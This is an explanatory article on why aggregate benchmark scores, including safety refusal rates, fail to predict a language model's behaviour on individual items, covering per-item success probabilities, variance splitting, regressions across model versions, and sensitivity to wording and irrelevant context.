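# When aggregate benchmark scores fail to predict a model's behaviour on individual cases

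## What does a benchmark score say about a single case?

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for testing AI models, with a rule for marking the answers. Developers, researchers and government institutes use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some benchmarks measure safety instead of skill, for instance by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it declines. The result is usually a single percentage, averaged over all the questions or tasks. But people often want to know how the model will do on a single case, such as a particular question, a customer's task or a dangerous request.

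An item is one test question, task or request. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines it similarly as "an individual question or problem in an evaluation". A judge, either a person or another model, marks each response. In the simplest case, the mark is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the aggregate score is the average mark over all the items.

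The same model can get the same item right in one run and wrong in the next. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, normally picking each piece at random from a weighted list of options. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, but setting it to zero does not remove all the variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it, and still got different outcomes. They attributed the remaining differences to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the servers.

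So each item has a per-item success probability, p: the share of repeated runs on that item, under fixed settings, in which the model succeeds. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, turn this into a statistical model of benchmarking. Item i has its own probability p_i, each run on it is a toss of a coin with that bias, and the score estimates the mean of the biases:

aggregate score ≈ (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n) / n.

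The mean of a model's success probabilities on n items does not determine the probability for any one item, unless they are all 0 or all 1. How much this matters depends on how the probabilities are spread. Zhang and colleagues ran four open models 50 times on every prompt of four benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, most of the probabilities were near 0 or 1. On three benchmarks that demand more reasoning or instruction following, they were scattered over the whole range, so on many items the models succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

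### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models face the same 100 harmful requests, and success means declining. Model A has a 1% chance of failing on each request. Model B always fails on request 37 and never fails on the other 99. Both models have an average success probability of 0.99.

B scores exactly 99 on every run of the test. A scores 100 on about 37% of runs, 99 on another 37%, and less on the rest. An evaluator who runs the test once and gets 99 cannot tell which kind of model produced it, and the difference matters to anyone with a particular request in mind. B gives a harmful answer every time it receives request 37. A can give a harmful answer to any request but does not always do so, and a person who can keep retrying will eventually get one.

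The 99% score doesn't show which model is better to have. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted by researchers there to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), favours B because failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks allow "targeted mitigation", while failures that vary from run to run do not. This is right once somebody has found number 37. Until then, nobody knows where B's weakness is, and if number 37 is the most dangerous request on the list, B is much the worse model to release.

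Real models mix the two patterns. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate scientific simulation software, compared four runs of GPT-5.1 on 200 questions. The model got 40 questions wrong every time, 42 right every time, and the other 118 right in some runs and wrong in others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found something similar with 50 tasks run five times each. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, 12 passed every time. The measured amount of instability can also differ between campaigns. In the same paper, 25% of tasks were classed as varying in one campaign and 46% in another, though both used the same model and configuration. The choice of tasks does not easily explain so wide a gap.

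Safety tests show the mixture too. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested Gemma 3n E4B, a small open model, on 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench. It ran each prompt five times, and then 150 times in a separate run. The rate of unsafe responses was 0.63% both times, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 84 to 290.

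Gemma falls between A and B. If every prompt had carried the same 0.63% risk of failure, roughly 3,500 would have failed at least once in 150 tries. If all the risk had been in prompts that fail every time, only about 36 would have failed. The actual number was 290, much closer to the second figure, and those prompts failed about one time in eight on average. The steady 0.63% average would have looked the same under any of the three patterns. A few of the rarest failures may be marking errors, because the automated judge agreed with a human marker on only 80% of 200 checked responses.

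### Splitting the variance

The standard way to tell such patterns apart is to split the variance of a single mark. Draw an item at random, run the model on it once, and let Y be the mark, 1 or 0. For an item with success probability p, the mark has mean p and variance p(1−p). The law of total variance then gives

Var(Y) = E[p(1−p)] + Var(p),

where E is the average over items. The first part is within-item variation: it comes from differences between runs of the same model on the same item, and it is largest when p is near one half. The second is between-item variation, which comes from differences in p from one item to another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the names "prediction noise" and "data noise" for the two.

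| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate score | 99% | 99% |
| Within-item part, E[p(1−p)] | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Between-item part, Var(p) | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Total, Var(Y) | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Success probability on the worst item | 99% | 0% |

The totals are equal because each depends only on μ, the average of p. The within-item part is μ − E[p²] and the between-item part is E[p²] − μ². Adding them cancels E[p²], the only term that depends on how success is spread over the items, and leaves μ(1−μ).

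One run on each freshly drawn item therefore cannot separate the two parts. The evaluator gets a string of independent ones and zeros, with ones appearing at rate μ. If A fails 1% of the time on every request, and B always fails on 1% of requests and never on the rest, their strings have exactly the same probability distribution. Running a million more items once each would give a very precise estimate of μ but no information about the split.

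A second run on the same item distinguishes A from B, because the chance that both runs succeed is E[p²], the term that dropped out. When a request that has just failed is sent again, A fails 1% of the time and B fails every time, so a few repeats are usually enough to tell them apart. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) has the same problem with a more elaborate statistical model, which includes separate terms for systems, items and judges. With one run per combination, the random residue and the most detailed interaction are "not separately identified", so the study uses three runs.

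Repeats do less for the aggregate than one might hope. With n items and k runs on each, the variance of the score is, as Zhang and colleagues show,

E[p(1−p)]/(nk) + Var(p)/n,

and k appears only in the first term. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the case where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two runs per question cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. An evaluator with a fixed budget who wants only the average therefore has good reason to spend it on new items after the first few repeats. That is sound economy, and it is also part of the reason why published results so often hold little evidence about any particular item.

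Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem. In an example of Miller's, p is again spread evenly at the normal setting, and at temperature zero the model always gives whichever answer was more likely for each item. The within-item part vanishes, the between-item part triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and the total is unchanged. This turns a model somewhat like A into one like B. Wang found the same shift in real data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. In comparisons between pairs of models, most of the variation was within items at temperature 0.8 and between items at 0.2, with a similar total at both. A success probability therefore depends on the model, the item and the settings, and a figure measured at one temperature may not hold at another.

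Low within-item variation doesn't make a model safe, either. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes by averaging (2p−1)² over tasks. This equals 1 − 4E[p(1−p)], so it rises as within-item variation, E[p(1−p)], falls. In their tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, consistency stayed modest even among recent models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. B would score a perfect 1 on this measure because it fails number 37 every time, while A would score 0.96.

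### Accuracy on a list and accuracy over a population

An evaluator who reports 83% may mean either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in February as NIST report AI 800-3, distinguishes the two. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, which is the mean of p over that set. Generalized accuracy is performance over all potential questions similar to those, of which the benchmark is a sample.

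Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may have nearly the same point estimates, but their uncertainty differs. Benchmark accuracy treats the questions as fixed, so only within-item variation makes the score uncertain. Generalized accuracy also includes between-item variation, because another draw of questions would have given another score, so its margins of error are wider. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the publication, notes that in the data from 22 models, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model is better at the benchmark's questions, but there is no good evidence that it is better at questions of that kind.

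Wang argues that the narrower reading is seldom right, since most people who run a test care about the ability it is meant to measure. The exceptions are tests whose particular questions matter for their own sake, such as a driving test with public questions. A list of hazardous requests that a model must refuse looks like another exception, if those specific requests are the ones that worry the evaluator.

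Keller and colleagues also estimate how much of the variance in results comes from differences between questions and how much from differences between runs on the same question. They use a generalized linear mixed model, a form of regression that estimates each question's difficulty and treats those difficulties as draws from a common distribution. The split can differ even when average scores are similar. A set of tested models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether a logical argument is valid. Both tasks come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Compared with the fallacies task, the penguin task had larger differences between questions and more consistent results across runs on the same question.

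A correct answer to a penguin question is thus fairly good evidence that the model will answer the same question correctly again, while a correct answer to a fallacy question is weaker evidence. Readers cannot see this difference from the 83% alone. However, the comparison relies on a fitted statistical model and pools several language models, so it describes the tasks better than it describes any one system.

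Benchmark accuracy is an average over a list of items and generalized accuracy an average over a population, so p for a single item may be far from both.

An average does constrain its parts a little. If the true failure rate over a list is 1%, at most a tenth of the items can have a failure probability of 10% or more, and at most one in fifty can reach 50%. But a list of 100 items could still include one that fails every time. To guarantee from the average alone that no item exceeds 1%, the average failure rate on those 100 items would have to be no higher than 0.01%. If a request is a random draw from the tested population and nothing else is known about it, the aggregate is exactly the right probability to use. It can be wrong for a particular request, or for one that somebody picked because it gets the response they want.

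### Three strengths of claim

Readers can easily mistake "the model refuses 99% of hazardous requests" for "the model will refuse this hazardous request". Distinguishing three claims helps avoid this mistake.

The weakest claim is that the model fails no more than, say, 1% of the time, averaged over a stated population of requests. Aggregate scores are evidence for claims of this kind, and often good evidence. This claim holds for both Model A and Model B.

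A stronger claim bounds the probability of failure for one fixed wording. For example, the probability of a harmful answer to one exact text, under specified settings, is at most 1%. Broadwater and Broadwater define their target as the failure probability of a single prompt, with the model, settings and judging held fixed. A satisfies the claim for all 100 requests, while B satisfies it for 99 but always gives a harmful answer to request 37. If the bound holds for every request in a class, it also holds for the average rate over the class. But a low average rate does not imply that the bound holds for every request, as B shows.

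The strongest claim is a bound that holds for one request however it is worded. People who want dangerous information can word their request differently from the evaluator, and a model that always declines one wording may answer a paraphrase. The bound must therefore hold for the worst wording, because an average over wordings is another aggregate. A model that declines 99 paraphrases of a request and always answers the hundredth has the same problem as model B, but within a single request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the probability of harm for one query, the effect of rewriting that query, and the risk over a distribution of queries.

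The measurement network's guide recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. For the strongest claim, that means searching over wordings. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the wordings on which a model does worst are often specific to that model, so a list of bad phrasings collected from one model can't be assumed to apply to another.

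From here on, a per-case guarantee means a justified bound of the second kind, which covers one fixed wording, or of the third kind, which covers one request under any wording. A bound of the third kind is incomplete until someone states which rewordings count as the same request.

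## Can a model improve on average and get worse on particular items?

A per-item success probability applies to only one version of a model, and developers replace their models often. OpenAI normally gives customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and most of their software must then run on a successor. The successor can be worse at some of the items a customer relies on even if its aggregate score is higher, and a higher score is the usual argument for switching.

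Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how often this happens. They ran each of 900 items 50 times on each of three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and changed only the model's name in the requests. Five hundred items came from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, and 100 came from the hard part of Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics problems. The other 300 made up all of IFBench, which tests whether a response follows precise instructions that a program can check.

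### When an item counts as changed

Two sets of 50 runs on the same item will usually differ a little by chance, so Xu and Wu needed rules for deciding which items had a real change in accuracy. Suppose the old model gets an item right in 40 of 50 runs and the new one in 25.

1. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of so uneven a split by chance. Pool the 100 runs, 65 of them correct, and deal them at random into two groups of 50. A split as unlikely as 40 and 25 turns up about 0.3% of the time. This is the item's p-value.
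2. A correction allows for the number of items. If nothing had changed on 500 items, a 5% cut-off could still produce some 25 false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the n items by p-value, smallest first, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/n, and accepts the first k items. On average, at most 5% of the accepted items are then false alarms.
3. The success rate must also have moved by at least 20 percentage points. The item in the example moved by 30, so it has reliably regressed. An equally large rise would make it reliably improved.
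4. An item that does not pass is "practically equivalent" if the 95% confidence interval for its change lies entirely between −20 and +20 points. Otherwise it is inconclusive.

Halving the 20-point minimum adds at most two points to the share of changed items on any benchmark, because 50 runs are too few to establish shifts much smaller than 20 points. An item that the old model gets right half the time, for example, has to move by nearly 30 points to pass the first two steps.

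Xu and Wu then tested the whole procedure against a permutation null, which simulates the results expected if the versions did not differ. For each item, they pooled the 100 runs, split them at random into two mock versions and reran the classification, repeating this 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the share of items classified as changed was zero for every benchmark and every upgrade, so the procedure seldom flags items when none have changed. This falls slightly short of a guarantee for each flagged item, because the correction in step 2 becomes more lenient when many items have changed, and a few unchanged items can then be flagged too.

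### Gains and losses on the same benchmark

Xu and Wu compared each model with the next, and also GPT-5.4 directly with Sol. The average change is in percentage points, and the other columns are percentages of items.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Average change | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed | Practically equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 77.0 | 9.8 |
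| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 55.7 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 80.4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 57.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 76.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 15.0 |
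| GPT-5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 54.3 | 21.7 |

Every row has items that improved and items that regressed. The arithmetic behind this is simple. The change in the average is the mean of the changes on the n items,

average change = (sum of all gains − sum of all losses) / n,

and many different pairs of sums give the same difference. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the average on Omni-MATH hard rose by 7.3 points, while 17% of items reliably improved and 6% reliably regressed. Each of those six regressions was worth at least 20 points on its item, so together they took at least 1.2 points off the average. On IFBench the same upgrade brought a net gain of 1.9 points, and the 25 items that regressed had cost at least 1.7.

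An upgrade can also reverse changes from the previous one. On Omni-MATH hard, 23 items changed reliably between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and 24 between GPT-5.5 and Sol, but only 15 between GPT-5.4 and Sol. Sol must have at least partly reversed many of the changes that came with GPT-5.5.

An evaluator who runs each item once per version will miss many reliable regressions. Xu and Wu drew one run at random from each set of 50 and compared the verdicts. Of the 202 reliable regressions across all nine rows, 87 appeared in the single runs as a change from right to wrong, 105 showed no difference, and 10 went from wrong to right. A change from right to wrong in single runs is also weak evidence of a regression. Of the 175 items that changed this way, only those 87, about half, had reliably regressed.

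An increase in one kind of safety failure can also offset a decrease in another. In its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes taking past conversations with GPT-5.5, having Sol rewrite the last response, and using automatic labels to count violations of its content rules. It forecast about the same overall rate of violations for Sol as for GPT-5.5. Within that total, disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed mental-health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. These are changes in whole categories rather than individual cases, and one of them could be due to chance, because OpenAI used a lenient 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of categories.

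### How far the result reaches

Most items did not reliably change. The table compares 900 items across three upgrades, and 457 of those 2,700 comparisons (17%) showed a reliable change. Another 1,868 were practically equivalent, and 375 were inconclusive.

Even 17% is probably too high for an ordinary workload, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which results could change. An item that every version always gets right cannot show a regression, so they screened 30 items from each of eleven candidate benchmarks and counted those on which at least one of the three models succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. In each of three subject areas, they chose the benchmark with the highest share of such items, requiring at least 35%. The share was 70% for Omni-MATH hard and 7% for MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of general knowledge. On a benchmark like MMLU-Pro, or in a business whose requests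 are mostly easy, a model can improve or get worse on far fewer items.

Xu and Wu also tested only OpenAI's models, querying them one after another over two weeks, so a change in OpenAI's servers during that time would look like a difference between versions. OpenAI has since released newer models, described in its *Using GPT-6*. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found the same general pattern in language software that predates all these models, where the share of newly wrong answers could exceed the gain in accuracy. Even retraining the same system from a different random starting point made at least 1.55% of results regress.

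### A regression that depends on the marking

IFBench has two official ways of marking the same response. Strict marking applies each check to the response as it stands, while loose marking repeats the checks after tidying up some surface formatting. Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking and 0.04 points below under loose marking.

Nearly all of the average loss therefore came from formatting. Xu and Wu recorded format failures in 771 of 15,000 responses with GPT-5.5 and 1,352 with Sol, again a rise of 3.9 points. Whether that counts as a regression depends on how the output is used. A person may not notice a stray symbol, but a program that expects an exact format may stop working.

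The shares of changed items in the table are based on strict marking, so the 13.3% of IFBench items that regressed under Sol may not have regressed for a user who tolerates small formatting errors. Items may still have changed under loose marking despite the 0.04, because that figure is also an average, and gains and losses can cancel in it.

### Evidence from smaller models

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) had already made a similar comparison with much smaller open models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, and each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The newer versions scored 1.6 and 2.8 points higher, respectively. By Cacioli's measure, results changed reliably on about 21% of items for Llama and 28% for Qwen, with some items improving and others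 getting worse. Among the items that could show a change, Llama 3.1 got worse on more physics questions than it improved on, and Qwen 3 did the same in law.

Cacioli's measure is the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has changed by more than the error of the test. It divides the change in an item's success rate by a standard error, and a result beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as reliable. Cacioli uses one standard error for all the items in a pair of versions, though results vary much more from run to run on items of medium difficulty than on very easy or very hard ones. For Llama, a shift of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But if an item's true success probability is 50% in both versions, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least that much about half the time, so some of the Llama changes are probably false alarms. Larger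 shifts are safer evidence. Among the changed Qwen items, the median shift was nine answers in ten, which chance cannot plausibly explain.

The paper's Llama counts are also inconsistent. It reports in one place that 426 items changed reliably, which fits the 21%, and in another that 321 improved and 270 deteriorated, a total of 591. Until the two counts are reconciled, the Llama total is best treated as rough.

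Qwen got worse on 254 items between versions. In Cacioli's permutation test, which shuffled the version labels, the 95th percentile was 299 losses, so shuffling alone could produce as many as Qwen had. This does not establish that the losses were noise. Tossing a fair coin for the direction of each of the 560 Qwen items that changed would give almost exactly the same 95th percentile. If the shuffling worked that way, the test shows only that losses were not unusually common among the changes, and it has little bearing on whether the items changed at all.

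For the Llama pair, Cacioli also tried the test that takes the least compute, a single greedy run (temperature zero) of each model. Of the 425 items that had reliably changed over ten runs, this test missed 179, or 42%. It flagged 329 items as changed, but 83 of these, or 25%, had not reliably changed. Cacioli describes this as falsely flagging 25% of unchanged items, and Xu and Wu repeat the phrase, but the 25% is a share of the flagged items. The 83 items are about 5% of the roughly 1,570 unchanged items. Some of the mismatch between the greedy and ten-run results may also come from the difference in temperature.

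### Regression toward the mean

In Cacioli's data, the items the old model did best on were the most likely to get worse. Among the Llama items that could show a change, the old model had a success rate of 80% or more on 187. Of these, 105 deteriorated and none improved. The old model had a success rate of 20% or less on another 454 items, of which 163 improved and none deteriorated.

Some of the drop on particular items is regression toward the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts that Francis Galton described the effect over a century ago, when he found that tall parents have children who are on average shorter than they are. A measured success rate is the true rate plus or minus some luck. Some items with nine or ten right answers out of ten have a true rate of 70% and had a lucky set of runs. If all the items with nine or ten right answers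 are run again, even on the same model, many will score lower.

Two features of the study make this pattern stronger. An item answered correctly nine times out of ten can gain only one more correct answer, and a change of one answer never counts as reliable. Cacioli also excluded items that both versions always got right, so an item with a perfect old score stayed in this part of the analysis only if the new version did worse on it. Neither these features nor luck explains why Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law. Cacioli attributes those differences to training.

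Running each item 50 times instead of ten greatly reduces the part of the drop that is due to luck. But no number of runs removes a second kind of regression toward the mean, which arises because two versions of a model have different strengths. If items are chosen because the old version is strongest on them, the new version will tend to be a little weaker on those items, even if it is equally good or slightly better overall. Customers make this kind of choice when they build a product around what the current model does well. An upgrade is therefore likely to look worse on their cases than on a public benchmark, and some of those losses will be real.

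### What to test before changing models

OpenAI advises running representative requests on both models before switching. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* shows why public scores are a poor substitute for this testing. Toloka, a company that evaluates AI systems, ran 711 simulated office workflows five times each and passed a run only if the database ended in exactly the right state. Sol scored about four points lower than GPT-5.5 on these workflows, although it had beaten GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public evaluations of AI agents. In one case, the failing model correctly calculated a $662 refund but then paid out $697.

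Across four comparisons of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 models, Toloka counted 123 cases in which a task went from at least four successes in five attempts to at most one, and 30 that went the other way. Chance alone would produce about equal numbers of each, so most of the excess needs another explanation. That explanation may be a change in how OpenAI ran the models rather than a difference between the models themselves. Toloka cannot rule this out because it tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July.

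A user with a list of important requests should run each one several times on both versions, with the same settings, and compare the results item by item before looking at the average. A few runs will catch only large changes. With ten runs per version, an item that the old model always gets right has to fall to five out of ten before Fisher's test gives a p-value below 5%, even without correcting for testing many items. With 50 runs, a fall to 44 is enough. The old model should get fresh runs too, because the results that first put an item on the list may have been due to luck. The list should also include requests that the old model handles badly, because otherwise the test can find hardly any gains.

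Marking should be strict if a program will read the output and looser if a person will. If a model does the marking, evaluators should use the same version throughout. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept the instructions fixed and updated only the model that judged how well a passage answers a search query. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite replaced version 3.1, agreement with human graders rose, but the new judge misgraded 5.7% of the cases that the old one had graded correctly. An evaluator who updates the judge and the tested model together cannot tell which model's behaviour changed.

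Toloka also recommends keeping the old model available. Developers could then send only the risky requests back to it, which would fix some failures but lose answers that only the new model gets right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried this with small open models, sending back the 10% of items that looked most likely to have regressed. Of three cases they describe, only one brought a clear net gain, which was three more tasks solved out of 164 programming tasks (1.8 points).

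A threshold of 20 points is far too coarse for hazardous requests. Under Xu and Wu's rules, an item that went from no failures in 50 runs to one would count as practically equivalent. That is reasonable for a mathematics question, but for a request that a model must always refuse, the same change could mean that a harmful answer that was practically unobtainable is now available to anyone who asks a few dozen times.

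## How much do wording and irrelevant context change individual answers?

A model's chance of success on an item also depends on the exact text it receives. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's results when the wording, format or surrounding text changes but the task does not. Such changes are routine outside a benchmark. Two customers seldom phrase a question the same way, and a coding assistant may read thousands of lines of files before it reaches the relevant line.

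### Meaningless text before the question

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed meaningless text before benchmark questions. They generated random strings of three to eight letters, removed any that are common in English, and joined the rest into ten passages. Each passage was 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), or about 21,000 characters.

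The questions came from four benchmarks: 500 each from MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). Eight models answered every question 20 times without a passage and 20 times with one, twice for each of ten passages. Another model marked the answers.

Let Δ_i be the success rate on item i with a passage, averaged over all ten, minus the rate without one. The mean of Δ_i is the change in the aggregate score. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang add two measures:

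- Instability is the average absolute change per item, (|Δ_1| + … + |Δ_n|) / n. Gains and losses cancel in the mean of Δ_i, but here they add up.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average drop among the 10% of items that lost the most.

Sampling noise inflates both figures, because chance differences between two sets of 20 runs count as change, and items that had unlucky runs tend to end up in the worst tenth.

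To correct for this, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang simulate experiments in which the passages have no effect. For each item, they draw a mock baseline and ten mock passage groups from the runs without a passage, and compute both measures. They repeat this 1,000 times and subtract each measure's simulated average from its observed value. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, the correction reduces instability from 6.5 to 4.3 points and worst-tail degradation from 30.7 to 19.7.

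The table gives the corrected results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points except for the first column of figures.

| Model | Accuracy without a passage | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
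| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

The passages changed GPT-4.1's scores on individual questions but left its average unchanged. Its instability was 4.3, so the gains and losses must each have been worth about 2.1 points of the average. The 50 worst-hit questions account for nearly all of the losses, since they make up a tenth of the items and a drop of 19.7 points on them lowers the average by 2.0 points.

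The exact size of that drop is uncertain. As a check, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang used half of the runs to choose the worst-hit items and the other half to measure the drop. The drop was 23.5 points for GPT-4.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 14 to 34.

GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that ran without reasoning. Across the four benchmarks, its instability never exceeded 4.9 points and its worst-tail degradation never exceeded 12.2. By comparison, Mistral Large 3 lost 53.2 points on the worst tenth of GPQA. Low figures can also result from low accuracy. GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it answered just 3.8% of the questions correctly, so its score had little room to fall.

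Some of the failures are on simple questions. One MMLU-Pro question asks for 22 / 2 + 9. Without a passage, GPT-5.4 started with the wrong option, then corrected itself and chose 20. With a passage, it correctly calculated 22 / 2 as 11, but then added 9 and got 19.

These measures can also miss changes. Δ_i averages over ten passages, so it would show no change if five passages helped the model on an item and five hurt it by the same amount. Two runs per passage are too few to detect these opposing effects.

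### Which items change

The affected questions differ from model to model. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang correlated the per-question changes for every pair of models and found a mean correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. Each model's worst-affected tenth contained 50 questions, and two models had about 8 of these in common on average, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

When the researchers split one model's runs into two random halves, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, so noise does not explain the missing correlation between models. Each model has a fairly reproducible set of fragile items, but a list compiled from one model is nearly useless for another. In a smaller test with local models, the changes measured in Gemma 4 12B before its final training had a correlation of only 0.01 with those measured afterwards, so even a new version of the same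 model may need a new list.

Three judge models flagged questions that were ambiguous or incomplete, but these flags did not predict the size or direction of the changes in GPT-5.4's results.

The model's uncertainty was more useful. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang measured it as p(1−p), the variance of a single mark on an item, where p is the success rate without a passage. On one scale, its correlation with the squared change was 0.66, but both quantities were calculated from the same baseline runs, so chance variation in those runs affected both. When the researchers used separate runs for each, the correlation fell to 0.21. With so few runs, noise would limit even a perfect relationship to about 0.43, so 0.21 is a modest but real association.

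Uncertainty did not predict whether extra text would help or harm the model's answer to an item. An evaluator can still use it to choose which items to test more thoroughly.

### Length, kind of text and reasoning

Even ten tokens of pseudo-words caused noticeable instability. For GPT-5.4, worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Passage length also changed which items were affected. The per-item changes from 10-token passages correlated only weakly with those from 10,000-token passages (0.08 for GPT-5.4 and 0.24 for GPT-5.5). Testing a question after a short preamble is therefore poor evidence of how the model will answer it at the end of a long document.

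Real users do not send pages of random letters, so Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also tested random web pages, random tokens and earlier conversations about unrelated questions. All three caused instability in GPT-5.4, and the earlier conversations, which most resemble ordinary use, caused the most. The items affected by different kinds of text partly overlapped, with a mean correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro.

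In the main experiment, reasoning was off or set as low as the model allowed, so the results apply to models that answer with little or no working. Even a low level of reasoning sharply reduced both measures for GPT-5.4. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4.

Raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not further reduce worst-tail degradation for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made few calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Turning reasoning on is an easy precaution for someone who needs a particular answer to hold up in a long conversation, but it doesn't replace testing that question in a realistic context.

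### Rewording and reformatting

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) searched through 320 ways of laying out the same task, varying details such as colons, capital letters and line breaks. On one task, Llama 2 70B scored 80% with the best layout and 27% with the worst. On another, its scores ranged only from 51% to 54%.

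In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions 100 times with the opening "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". The overall results did not differ significantly, but the success rate on one question differed by 61 percentage points, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction.

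Meincke and colleagues picked out the largest of 198 differences, which exaggerates them, and did not correct for this. Even so, 17 of the 20 differences they list would still be significant after a strict correction for 198 tests. GPT-4o is an old model, but with 100 runs per wording, this is unusually direct evidence that a trivial change can greatly affect results on one question while barely changing the average.

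In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases of whole questions. A model wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on SimpleQA with the original wordings and 38.4% when each question received its most common grade across the wordings. But for 13.9% of questions, the most common grade differed from the grade on the original wording.

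The 13.9% includes switches from a wrong answer to "I don't know", because SimpleQA grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Such switches must explain most mismatches for the weakest models. For example, Qwen 3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8% but got only about 1% of the questions right.

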